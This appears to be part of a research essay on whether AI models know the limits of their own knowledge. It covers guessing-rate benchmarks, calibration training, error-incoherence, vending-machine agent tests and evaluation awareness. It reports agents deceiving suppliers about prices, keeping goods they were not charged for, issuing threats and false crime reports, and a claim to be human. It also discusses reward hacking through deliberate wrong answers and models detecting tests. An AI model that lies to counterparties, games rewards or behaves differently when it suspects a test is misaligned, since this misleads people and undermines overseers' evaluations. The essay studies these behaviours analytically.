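Only three models scored above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8 and got 36% of the questions right. GPT-5 and Grok 4 got more right (39%), but GPT-5 guessed on 81% of the questions it couldn't answer correctly and Grok 4 on 64%. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a smaller model, got only 16% right but guessed on 26% of the questions it couldn't answer correctly.

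Jackson and colleagues compared the net scores with Artificial Analysis's general index of capability, a combination of ten other benchmarks. They concluded that general capability doesn't reliably predict either broad knowledge or a low guessing rate. For example, MiniMax M2 did well on the general index but often guessed, while Meta's older Llama 3.1 405B beat several models that are better at most other tasks. The company added in its announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), that larger models tended to know more but were not always more reliable.

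The claim about $c^*$ requires reliability to fall as capability rises. These results show only that a model can have one without the other.

### Why the guessing rate misleads on its own

Suppose two models each answer 100 questions:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 40 | 80 |
| Wrong | 30 | 15 |
| Declined | 30 | 5 |
| Guessing rate | 50% | 75% |
| Share of its answers that are wrong | 43% | 16% |
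| Net score | 10 | 65 |

Model B has the higher guessing rate but makes half as many false statements. The rate covers only the questions a model does not answer correctly, and B has just 20 of those, which are probably the hardest. The two models' rates therefore describe different sets of questions. If B were the successor to A, someone who looked only at the guessing rate would think reliability had fallen.

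Google's Gemini 3 Pro was a real example of this in late 2025. *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning* reports that its guessing rate was 88%, compared with 48% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. It still had the best net score, 13. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* attributes this mainly to its accuracy, which was 14 percentage points higher than Grok 4's.

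A model can also get a low rate by knowing little and declining often, and one that declined every question would have a rate of 0%. Knowing a little more can make it harder to decide which questions to decline. A model that knows no Hungarian can decline every question in Hungarian, but one that knows some has to judge each question separately.

The rate also does not separate bluffs from mistakes. When a model gives a wrong answer, it may have guessed, considering the answer unlikely to be right, or it may have been sure. It has a false belief about what it knows only in the second case. The instructions in AA-Omniscience discourage bluffing, but a model might bluff anyway if its training has rewarded it for doing so.

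### The figures for autumn 2026

Guessing rates among leading models now differ widely. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) reports 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Artificial Analysis' October post *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* reports 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and its November post *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* reports 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

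Carbon had the highest net score, 54, and Opus 5.5 came second with 48. Together with the guessing rates, these scores imply that Carbon got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong, while Opus 5.5 got about 65% right and 17% wrong. Opus 5.5 therefore knew somewhat more but made almost four times as many false statements. The third-best net score was 46, so Argon scored no higher than that and got at most about 48% right. Its very low guessing rate came with noticeably fewer correct answers than either of the other models gave.

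A developer can quickly change the guessing rate of its models. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's rate fell from 92% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% with GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose only modestly. The two models performed similarly on Artificial Analysis's general index, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks*, so a large gain in general capability can't explain the change. Google's rate fell from 88% with Gemini 3 Pro to 11% and 4% with two Gemini 4 models in about a year.

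In October 2026, Artificial Analysis introduced version 1.1, which removed questions that had become too easy, so comparisons across the year need some care. The later 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra doesn't show that OpenAI's models have started guessing more again. The change in questions is much less likely to explain a fall from 88% to 4%.

### Why training rewards guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace guessing to both stages of training. In the first stage, a model learns to predict text. Suppose its training text includes many sentences about birthdays but none that gives a particular person's. The model learns that a date comes next, but not which one. If it gives all 365 dates the same probability and picks one, it has predicted the text as well as it could, but it will be wrong 364 times out of 365.

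Kalai and colleagues turn this into a general result by comparing two tasks, producing valid statements and sorting valid statements from errors. Any model that can do the first can also do the second, since one can check whether it gives a statement a probability above a certain cut-off. Let $V$ be the set of valid statements, $E$ the set of plausible errors, and $\text{err}_{\text{sort}}$ the share of statements the model sorts wrongly when half are valid and half are errors. The share of errors in the text it produces then satisfies

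$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{sort}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

The term $\delta$ measures a simple form of miscalibration, the difference between how much probability the model gives to statements above the cut-off and how often such statements occur in the training text. Training to predict text tends to make $\delta$ small, because if the two amounts differed, rescaling the model's probabilities would improve its predictions. For birthdays that a model has never seen, sorting is little better than tossing a coin, so $\text{err}_{\text{sort}}$ is close to one half and nearly everything the model produces about them is wrong.

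A model's error rate on facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, is at least roughly the share of those facts that appear exactly once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This minimum holds even if the training text contains no mistakes. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of items that appeared once in a sample to estimate how much remained unseen.

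The result applies to models after the first stage of training and need not hold for finished systems. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can avoid hallucination on every input. Kalai and colleagues answer that a program with a list of stored answers and a calculator would never hallucinate if it said "I don't know" to everything else. The two groups define hallucination differently. According to the SHS paper, Xu and colleagues count any mismatch with the true answer as a hallucination, which would presumably include declining to answer.

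The second stage of training could teach models to decline to answer, but most benchmarks reward guessing. If a right answer earns one point and everything else earns nothing, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while declining earns 0. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine used right-or-wrong grading with no credit for "I don't know". Developers who choose models and training methods by such scores will tend to end up with models that guess.

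The proposed remedy is to state a confidence level $t$ in the question and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. A model with probability $p$ of being right then gains from answering when

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > t$$

For $t = 0.9$, the penalty for a wrong answer is 9 points. AA-Omniscience deducts 1 point, so answering raises a model's expected score only if the model is more than 50% sure.

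Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) show in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that accuracy scores can favour guessing over declining to answer. They had four leading models answer each of 4,326 factual questions twice and decline if the two answers disagreed. Every model gave fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the method. On the same questions, OpenAI's o4-mini scores slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although it answers almost everything and gets more than three quarters wrong.

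This experiment shows which models and methods an accuracy score selects, but doesn't measure how much of today's guessing comes from that selection. Training studies come closer to measuring this. In OpenAI's plots for GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, the model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and clearly less so afterwards. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, cites a study by Kirichenko and colleagues in which training models to reason made them 24% less likely, on average, to decline to answer when they should have. In a study by Yin and colleagues, also cited there, reinforcement learning on school maths problems made models more likely to call tools that didn't exist, even though the training involved no tools.

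Of the studies here, these two come closest to showing that gains in capability harm self-knowledge. But Kirichenko and colleagues' average comes from only two pairs of models. The harm may also come from the reward rather than from the gains in capability, since rewarding a model only for correct final answers in maths teaches it to always give an answer.

*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that a different reward gives a different result. Suppose a model answers a question, states a confidence $c$, and is rewarded using only the Brier score, so that the reward is $-(1-c)^2$ for a right answer and $-c^2$ for a wrong one. If it tries to answer correctly and has a 60% chance of being right, it does best by stating 60%, for an expected reward of $-0.24$. But it could get a higher reward, near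 0, by deliberately answering wrongly and stating a confidence near zero. It would then be very well calibrated, but its answers would be useless.

Adding one point for a right answer removes this incentive. The expected reward for a model with probability $p$ of being right is then

$$p\,\big(1-(1-c)^2\big) - (1-p)\,c^2$$

which is highest when $c = p$, where it equals $p^2$. The model does best by being as accurate as it can and then stating its true chance of success. Tan and colleagues found that the deliberate errors do occur when they train on ordinary datasets with badly designed rewards, and that rewards of the second kind resist them.

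### The "scaling law of miscalibration"

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, argue that making models more capable does not cure overconfidence. They call this a "scaling law of miscalibration". They gave 12 leading models the same set of chemistry questions and asked for a confidence with each answer. To calculate the calibration error, one groups the answers by stated confidence, takes the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, with larger groups counting for more. The table shows seven of the 12 models, and an 8-billion-parameter model that Zhang and colleagues trained themselves:

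| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.8% | 83.8% | 0.027 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained for calibration | 80.6% | 77.0% | 0.141 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.9% | 80.2% | 0.080 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72.4% | 87.4% | 0.155 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.9% | 99.7% | 0.278 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 71.4% | 92.9% | 0.214 |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.3% | 60.8% | 0.106 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 56.7% | 100% | 0.433 |

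Zhang and colleagues report that only Claude Opus 4.6, of the 12 models, had near-perfect calibration, though the two GPT models were fairly close. Opus 4.6 was also the most accurate of the 12, whereas if high capability caused a breakdown, we would expect the most accurate model to be poorly calibrated.

The name "scaling law" is misleading because it usually refers to a formula for how performance changes with a model's size or training, and Zhang and colleagues offer no such formula for the 12 models. Across these models, calibration error falls as accuracy rises, with a correlation of about −0.87. This is partly due to how calibration error is calculated. If a model is always 100% confident, its calibration error equals its share of wrong answers. DeepSeek-V3.1 was always 100% confident and got 43.3% of its answers wrong, so its calibration error was 43.3%. It could reduce this error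 by learning more chemistry, without getting any better at noticing its own mistakes.

The four models with an accuracy of 71% to 73% avoid this problem because they got almost the same number of questions right. Their calibration errors still range from 0.080 to 0.278.

Zhang and colleagues blame much of the overconfidence on a training method in which a model learns from a copy of itself that has seen extra information, such as the correct solution. That information justifies the copy's high confidence, but the model learns to imitate the confidence and won't have the information when someone uses it. Among Qwen3 models trained this way, from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters, average confidence stayed near 100% at every size.

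To remedy this, Zhang and colleagues have the model try each training question several times, usually eight, and replace the confidence it is trained to imitate with the share of attempts that succeeded. A model that solves a problem in six of eight attempts learns to state 75% confidence. With this training, the 8-billion-parameter model in the table had a lower calibration error than nine of the 12 leading models. The comparison favors it, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, because they had trained it on chemistry and the others had no special preparation. The same model without the remedy was just as accurate and had a calibration error of 0.157, so the improvement here was small.

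The benefit was larger in other experiments. With a different version of the basic training method, the remedy cut the error on chemistry from 0.486 to 0.266 without reducing accuracy. Some of the benefit carried over to a new subject. A model trained to use software tools and tested on chemistry had an error of 0.358 with the remedy and 0.599 without it.

These results are good, but the trained models still aren't perfectly calibrated. On the tool tasks, one model's average confidence was within a percentage point of its accuracy, but only because overconfidence on some answers cancelled out underconfidence on others. Its calibration error was 0.228. Training changed the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, from overconfident to underconfident. It was right about 58% of the time, but its average stated confidence was only about 30%.

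### What would still support a threshold

Models of similar ability differ so much in how often they guess and how well calibrated they are that capability alone can't determine either. Capability may still affect both, but its effect is hard to isolate because the models also differ in their training data, rewards and developers. For example, greater capability could make calibration harder while better training more than makes up for it.

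To separate the two, researchers could train models of different sizes in the same way and choose questions for each model so that it gets about half right. This would remove the advantage that an overconfident model gains from knowing more. If calibration improved up to a certain size and then got worse, that would be evidence for a threshold. Zhang and colleagues used part of this design with Qwen3 models and found overconfidence at every size. But their largest model had 32 billion parameters, so they could not have seen a breakdown that occurs only in much more capable systems.

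A model may be poorly calibrated only because its developer didn't try very hard. It would be more worrying if calibration training worked up to some level of capability and then stopped working. Lack of effort would be a less likely explanation if several developers repeatedly failed with methods that had worked on slightly weaker models. The recent guessing rates suggest that this isn't happening, since Google reached 11% with the model that had the highest net score.

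According to Ravikumar, Bastounis and colleagues proved that a system that always answers, and reasons consistently however a question is worded, must hallucinate infinitely often on some classes of problems. Systems might become that consistent as they become more capable, so the theorem could imply a threshold, but only for systems that can't say "I don't know" in the right places. Even then, infinitely many errors can be a tiny fraction of all answers. Ravikumar doesn't claim that current models have the required consistency.

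The experiments described here all use questions with known answers. A model could learn to state sensible confidence on exam questions and still be badly overconfident about whether its plan will work or who is sending it instructions. Developers can't easily train a model to state sensible confidence in such beliefs, because they often don't find out whether it was right. Even excellent scores on AA-Omniscience would therefore not rule out a capability threshold for these beliefs.

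## Whether errors become less consistent on longer and harder tasks

A model that gets a question wrong may repeat the wrong answer or give a different one when asked again. A firm false belief would produce the same answer every time, while confusion would probably produce a mixture. Tests that ask each question only once can't distinguish the two. Short questions also reveal little about an agent that works for hours and has to build on what it believes it has already done.

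Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how consistent models' errors are and how this changes with task length and model size. They wanted to know whether very capable AI systems will fail by competently pursuing the wrong goal or by being a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal.

### Bias and variance

Suppose a model attempts the same task many times and each attempt gets a score. Bias is the gap between the average score and a perfect one. Variance measures how far the individual attempts scatter around their average. The average squared error is the sum of the squared bias and the variance, and error-incoherence is the share that comes from variance:

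$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance} \qquad\qquad \text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}$$

For example, if a model tries 30 times to fix a bug and its program passes a certain test 12 times, its average score is 0.4, counting a pass as 1 and a failure as 0. The squared bias is $0.6^2 = 0.36$ and the variance is $0.4 \times 0.6 = 0.24$, so the error is 0.60 and the error-incoherence is $0.24 / 0.60 = 0.4$. For a set of questions, Hägele and colleagues divide the sum of the variances by the sum of the errors.

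A model that makes exactly the same mistakes every time scores 0. One whose attempts scatter but are right on average scores 1. Because the measure is a proportion, it can rise while a model improves:

| | Squared bias | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| Larger model | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.6 |

The larger model has a fifth of the smaller model's error, and its variance is also lower. Its error-incoherence is three times as high only because its bias fell by a larger proportion than its variance.

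On a single pass-or-fail test, this happens automatically. If a model passes with probability $p$, then

$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{p(1-p)}{(1-p)^2 + p(1-p)} = p$$

So the better a model is at the test, the more "incoherent" its remaining failures are. With many tests, error-incoherence also depends on how the failures are spread across them. Suppose two models each pass half of their attempts at ten tests. Error-incoherence is 0 for a model that always passes the same five and fails the other five, and 0.5 for a model that passes every test half the time.

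### Longer reasoning

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025. The tasks were graduate-level science questions (GPQA), general-knowledge questions (MMLU), real software bugs (SWE-bench), and questions about a model's attitude to things like being switched off. They collected at least 30 attempts per question. For the science and knowledge questions, they put ten different sets of example questions in the prompt and took three answers with each. They also let the leading models assign a probability to each option instead of picking one, so that the answers could show when they were unsure.

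They then sorted the questions by how long the models reasoned about them. In every setting, error-incoherence was higher where the models reasoned longer or the agent took more actions. Bias was also higher on the questions that needed long reasoning, and error-incoherence rose only because variance grew faster. The result therefore doesn't follow from the definition of error-incoherence, although one commenter on the paper called it trivially obvious because models make more mistakes on harder tasks.

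Models reason for longer about harder questions, so difficulty could explain why their errors are less consistent after longer reasoning. Hägele and colleagues tested this by splitting the attempts at each question at the median amount of reasoning. Accuracy was about the same in both halves, but error-incoherence was clearly higher in the longer half. Both halves come from the same model answering the same question, so capability and difficulty can't explain the difference in error-incoherence. They found the same for software bugs when they compared runs with many actions to runs with few.

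Length may still be a symptom of confusion and not its cause. A confused model might think for longer, in which case cutting its thinking short wouldn't help. Experiments with reasoning budgets, settings that let a model think more or less, point in this direction. Larger budgets improved accuracy, and they slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. If long reasoning itself made errors less consistent, larger budgets should have increased error-incoherence. Hägele and colleagues suggest that models with a larger budget are better at going back and correcting their errors, though the companies haven't published how the settings work.

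Averaging several answers had a much larger effect. Hägele and colleagues took 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. The variance fell in proportion to the size of the group, as theory predicts, and the bias stayed the same. For the larger model in the table above, averaging ten answers would cut the variance from 0.03 to 0.003, and error-incoherence from 0.6 to

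$$\frac{0.003}{0.02 + 0.003} \approx 0.13$$

Averaging therefore reduces the variation between attempts but doesn't correct a false belief that every attempt shares. Agents can also rarely use it, because they can't repeat and average actions such as deleting a database.

Some questions about a model's attitudes had no right answer to measure bias against, so Hägele and colleagues removed the answer options, converted the models' free-text answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and measured how widely these scattered. The scatter was generally greater when the reasoning was longer. In the multiple-choice version, Sonnet 4 switched between two options on almost every attempt at a question about being disconnected. This was one of the most variable cases they found, but it shows that a single answer can reveal little about what a model believes or wants.

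### Larger models

The results for model size are much less clear. Hägele and colleagues compared Qwen3 models of different sizes, up to 32 billion parameters, on MMLU questions grouped by how long the largest model reasoned about them. Larger models were more accurate in every group. Their error-incoherence was lower on the easiest questions but stayed flat or rose on the hardest, with a noisy trend. As models grew, bias fell at a similar rate in all groups, but variance fell much more slowly on hard questions, so it made up more of the remaining error.

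The Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families gave broadly similar results, except that Llama 3's error-incoherence did not rise on the hardest MMLU questions. When Hägele and colleagues used both model size and reasoning length to predict error-incoherence, reasoning length was the better predictor.

The clearest increase with model size came from an artificial task. Hägele and colleagues recorded 20,000 runs of a simple optimiser, a program that moves downhill in small steps until it reaches the lowest point of a landscape, in this case a long, narrow, four-dimensional valley. They used these runs to train small language models, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to predict each next step. Each model then generated 2,048 steps on its own from each of 4,096 starting points, with every step depending on where its earlier steps had led.

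Larger models finished closer to the lowest point. Their bias fell much faster than their variance, so variance made up a larger share of their remaining error. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the models learn the right target sooner than they learn to keep heading for it. However, the models always chose their most likely output, so the variance comes from using different starting points, not from repeated attempts from the same one. The smallest models also had lower variance partly because they went off course and stopped making progress, which counts as being consistent.

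The paper also includes an older survey in which eleven people ranked 60 animals, humans, institutions and AI models. Some of them ranked by intelligence, and others by how well each one's behaviour fits a single set of goals. The entities judged more intelligent were also judged less coherent. The survey uses an everyday sense of coherence, which differs from both error-incoherence and the logical coherence of a set of beliefs.

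### The dispute over the paper

Hägele and colleagues originally called their measure "incoherence". A LessWrong post, *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objected that readers would take this to mean muddled thinking. It gives the example of a system with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, which hardly ever errs but has an error-incoherence above 0.99. Conversely, a broken model that gives the same answer to every question counts as perfectly coherent.

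The post also disputes the emphasis on size. It argues that larger models were no more incoherent than smaller ones in most of the experiments. Gemma 3's error-incoherence fell with size in four of the five groups of MMLU questions and rose slightly in the hardest. The post dismisses the rising trends for Qwen3 as noise. In the artificial task, the small models' bias came from a lack of skill rather than from having the wrong goal.

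The post's most important objection is to the conclusion that future AI failures may resemble industrial accidents more than the pursuit of a wrong goal. It argues that experiments on small models can't support this conclusion about a superintelligent system, meaning one far more capable than any human. A system that hid its aims would behave well during the tests, and the few errors it made could be completely random and would reveal nothing about its plans.

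One of the researchers replied under the post that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name, and agreed that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply for superintelligence. The revised paper uses the term "error-incoherence". Hägele and colleagues say in their revised blog post that the finding about longer tasks is their most robust and that the relationship with intelligence is inconsistent. In the revised abstract, they still state that larger models are more incoherent in several settings, and they still predict industrial accidents.

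A commenter agreed that the name was poor but defended the approach, arguing that if capable systems tended to become generally competent while acquiring the wrong goal, they would fail consistently in new situations because they would keep choosing whatever served that goal. Inconsistent failures are therefore some evidence that capable systems don't tend to develop this way. That seems right for systems that don't adjust their behaviour when someone is testing them, but the post's main concern is systems that do.

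The measure has a more basic limitation for anyone interested in a capability threshold $c^*$, because a model that had lost its grounding could still score very low. A man who firmly believes in a plot, for example, gives the same wrong answer every time, so his error-incoherence is close to zero. A high score is also compatible with firmly held false beliefs, because an agent could adopt a different one in each run and keep it until the run ends. The researcher who replied under the post says the paper did not study consistency within a single transcript. Checking for that requires reading what agents do over long runs.

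### What early agents came to believe

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) put language-model agents in charge of a simulated vending machine. Each agent started with $500 and paid a daily fee of $2. It had to find suppliers, order goods by email, have the machine restocked and set prices. Each step was easy, but a run could last 2,000 messages. The agent saw only the most recent part of its history, usually 30,000 tokens (short pieces of text), but it could keep notes.

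Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, ending with an average of $2,218 in cash and stock over five runs. One person who tried the task for five hours ended with $844. But every model had runs that went badly wrong, and many of them started with the same small mistake. A supplier's email gave a delivery date, and the agent assumed on the morning of that date that the goods had arrived. A person would probably have waited until the afternoon, but the agent tried to restock the machine and got an error.

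In Sonnet's shortest run, the agent also wrongly believed that it would fail after ten days without sales. It wrote to executives who didn't exist and declared the business closed. When it then noticed that the $2 fee was still leaving its account, it reported the fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. When the program prompted it to continue, it replied that the business was dead and that only crimes were occurring.

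Other models reacted differently. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its stock once, before the goods came, and concluded that the supplier had cheated it. It then sent increasingly extreme legal threats, including one that gave the supplier one second to respond. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it was down to its last few dollars when it still had about half its money. In its worst run, o3-mini wrote about 1,300 messages describing actions instead of using its tools to take them.

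These cases fit firm but ungrounded beliefs better than we would expect if the errors were incoherent. Sonnet's results varied enormously across the five runs, which looks like incoherence. But within the bad run, the agent used a single false belief to explain everything it saw, including the fee that should have refuted it.

Full memory does not seem to explain the agents' failures. Backlund and Petersson compared the day each model's memory filled with the day it stopped making sales, and found a correlation of only 0.167 across nine models. Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its memory was full, while Haiku stopped 24 days before. GPT-4o mini did worse with a larger memory than with a smaller one.

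The weaker models failed more often than the stronger ones, in similar ways. So even in early 2025, the pattern was the opposite of what would be expected from a capability threshold, although some of the strongest model's runs were as strange as any other model's.

Anthropic tried the same idea with real goods in its San Francisco office. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the shopkeeper, a version of Claude named Claudius, lost money and let employees talk it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. It also claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. It then invented a meeting with the company's security staff and decided that the episode was an April Fools' joke. This new false belief replaced the old one, so Claudius returned to normal the same day. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius to run a shop, but expected better tools and smarter models to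 fix most of the problems.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that newer models and tools had made the shop profitable by December 2025, though people could still manipulate the agent. Because the models and tools changed together, the improvement can't be credited to the models alone.

### Agents in late 2026

*Vending-Bench 2*, a harder version of the vending test, lasts a simulated year and takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Suppliers may try to cheat the agent, deliveries may be late, and customers may demand refunds. Its developer, Andon Labs, which Backlund and Petersson founded, reports that the top models use their tools at a steady rate throughout the year with no sign of getting worse. In the 2025 test, tool use fell over time for all the leading models.

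OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra leads with an average of $15,515 in the bank at the end of the year. In September 2026, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) added results of $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol, $10,537 for Grok 4.7 and $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5. Opus 5.5 earned less than its predecessor, Opus 5, which made $11,182. Low earnings don't have to come from false beliefs, since an agent that understands its situation perfectly may still be bad at negotiating. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy would make about $63,000, so even Astra earns only about a quarter of that.

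The striking failures now mostly involve dishonesty. Opus 5.5 once multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged the lower amounts. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not been charged for. An agent has to know the real prices to scale them down consistently, so Opus 5.5's false prices are evidence of a fairly good grip on reality, though the dishonesty is not reassuring.

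Models still hold ordinary false beliefs, and Andon Labs notes that they misremember prices all the time. It therefore counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model could see, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up. The first test could count some honest errors as lies, since a model can overlook a figure in that text. Andon Labs doesn't report how often models make honest errors, so we can't tell whether more capable models make fewer of them.

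Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* quotes the Cambridge ethicist Henry Shevlin, who thinks models have gone from a dreamy, confused state, in which they often didn't realise they were AIs, to a pretty good grasp of their situation. This is one observer's impression, but it matches the change in the vending runs.

A more demanding test gives a less flattering picture. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoVend*, had agents run 20 vending machines from a shared warehouse for 180 simulated days, starting with 40,000 yuan. Each of five models did this three times in the same simulated world:

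| Model | Average final assets (thousand yuan) | Spread between runs, as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309 | 11% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148 | 11% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 134 | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103 | 11% |
| Kimi K3 | 92 | 46% |

A simple program that follows fixed rules for ordering and pricing ended with 211,000 yuan, more than four of the five models did. Models that earned more weren't always more consistent between runs. Sonnet 5.5 was about as consistent as GPT-6.1 Sol but made far less money. Each model had three runs, so the figures for spread are rough.

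In 13 of the 15 runs, assets grew more slowly towards the end than near the beginning. In at least one case, Shi and colleagues found that the cause was higher costs. DeepSeek's model made more gross profit late in its runs but lost most of the gain to extra spending on storage and restocking visits. Seasons and stock levels also changed over the 180 days, so the slowdown could have causes other than agents losing track as a run gets longer. The agents still finished all 15 runs with more money than they started with, and the researchers don't describe any run that ended like Sonnet's in 2025.

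One of Kimi K3's runs contains almost the same mistake that derailed the early agents. On day 170 the agent tried to restock seven sites while an order was still on its way. It had seen that the warehouse held 4,701 items in total, but hadn't checked whether these included the products it needed. The system rejected all 49 requests. The agent then ended the day and waited for the delivery.

### Length of run and the ability to recover

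The reactions of Kimi K3 and the early agents suggest that recovery matters as much as the initial error. A small calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose an agent that sees its situation correctly has a chance $a$ each day of adopting a serious false belief, and an agent with such a belief has a chance $r$ each day of noticing and correcting it. If $a$ is 1% and the agent never recovers, it has a 97% chance of being deluded after a year. If it can recover, the chance levels off at

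$$\frac{a}{a+r}$$

With $r$ at 20%, this is just under 5%, however long the run lasts. So the length of a run matters much more for an agent that can't correct itself than for one that can. Hägele and colleagues similarly expect variance to build up over a sequence of actions unless something actively corrects it.

Some early agents recovered from their mistakes. In one run, Gemini 2.0 Flash declared that its business had failed and spent hundreds of messages complaining about its existence. Then it noticed from the date of an email that it had tried to restock before the goods arrived, and it started selling again. Such recoveries were rare in 2025. The best models perform steadily over a whole simulated year, which suggests that they make fewer serious mistakes or correct them faster. Andon Labs also gave agents better tools for notes and reminders in the new version, which may account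 for part of the improvement.

An agent sometimes repeats an error it has already corrected. On day 163 of one AutoVend run, GLM-5.3-Flash made four requests to place four units of a product when only three were left. After the system rejected the requests, the agent placed the three units correctly. Five days later it made the same four impossible requests and corrected them in the same way. Shi and colleagues chose this case and Kimi K3's as illustrations, so neither shows how common such cases are.

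Over two years, the runs got longer, the models became more capable, and spectacular breakdowns seem to have become rarer. That is hard to reconcile with a threshold $c^*$ anywhere in these models' range of capability, at least for beliefs about stock, money and deliveries. In the evidence on error-incoherence, inconsistency is also linked more clearly to length than to model size, but the models tested date from 2025. Newer results often lack the figures needed for this comparison. For example, International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions in a spreadsheet test correctly on all five attempts. Without its average accuracy on a single attempt, we can't tell whether it got the remaining questions wrong every time or only occasionally.

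False beliefs are also relatively easy to correct when running a vending machine, because an agent that wrongly thinks it has stock gets an error message as soon as it tries to use that stock. It may get no such message if it wrongly thinks its manager has approved a plan. Its chance of recovering from that belief could then be close to zero, even if it is excellent at correcting mistakes about inventory, and the length of the run would matter again.

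## Whether models can tell a real situation from a test

An agent that wrongly thinks it is in a test may never discover its mistake, because anything that happens next could be part of the test. But the people who set up the situation usually know whether it is a test, so this is one of the few beliefs about an agent's own situation that researchers can check against the facts.

If an agent mistakes a real situation for a test, it may hurt real people because it validly infers from that mistake that nobody will be hurt. The opposite mistake, treating a test as real, usually does no harm.

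"This is a test" can mean that someone is evaluating the agent, that the systems it uses are simulated, or that the people it deals with are part of the exercise. An agent can be right about one of these and wrong about the others.

### How researchers measure evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability or tendency to judge that it is being tested rather than used for real. Some models say when they suspect a test. Nolan (2025), in *‘I think you’re testing me’*, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 told safety researchers it would "prefer if we were just honest about what's happening".

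When a model doesn't say whether it thinks it is being tested, researchers can show it a transcript and ask how much it looks like a test, as Souly, Kirk and colleagues did in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026). Researchers can also search the model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test, or train a probe on its internal states.

These methods can give very different results for the same model. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises to see whether they would attack outsiders. In 2% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 considered in its reasoning that the exercise might be a test of its conduct. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it gave that as the purpose 45% of the time. It may have had suspicions that it didn't write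 down, or the question may have created them.

GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24% of runs and the other models in less than 10%. Forkast reports a figure of 41.1% from the testing organisation Apollo Research for Astra at high reasoning effort, but this measures evaluation awareness in different tests and isn't comparable with the 89%.

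*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) builds a probe from pairs of texts that differ in a single answer. For example, both texts ask whether the model is being evaluated, but one answers "yes" and the other "no". The average difference between the model's internal states for the two answers gives a direction, and the probe scores a new text by how far the model's internal state lies along it. Because tests often look different from ordinary use, the paper also checks whether simple rules based on prompt length or special symbols would do as well.

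*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) applied probes to four families of models and found that the probes separated tests from real use better in larger models. The improvement followed a power law, meaning that each doubling of model size multiplies the measured awareness by a constant factor. The usual score for such probes can't exceed 1, so this trend must eventually flatten.

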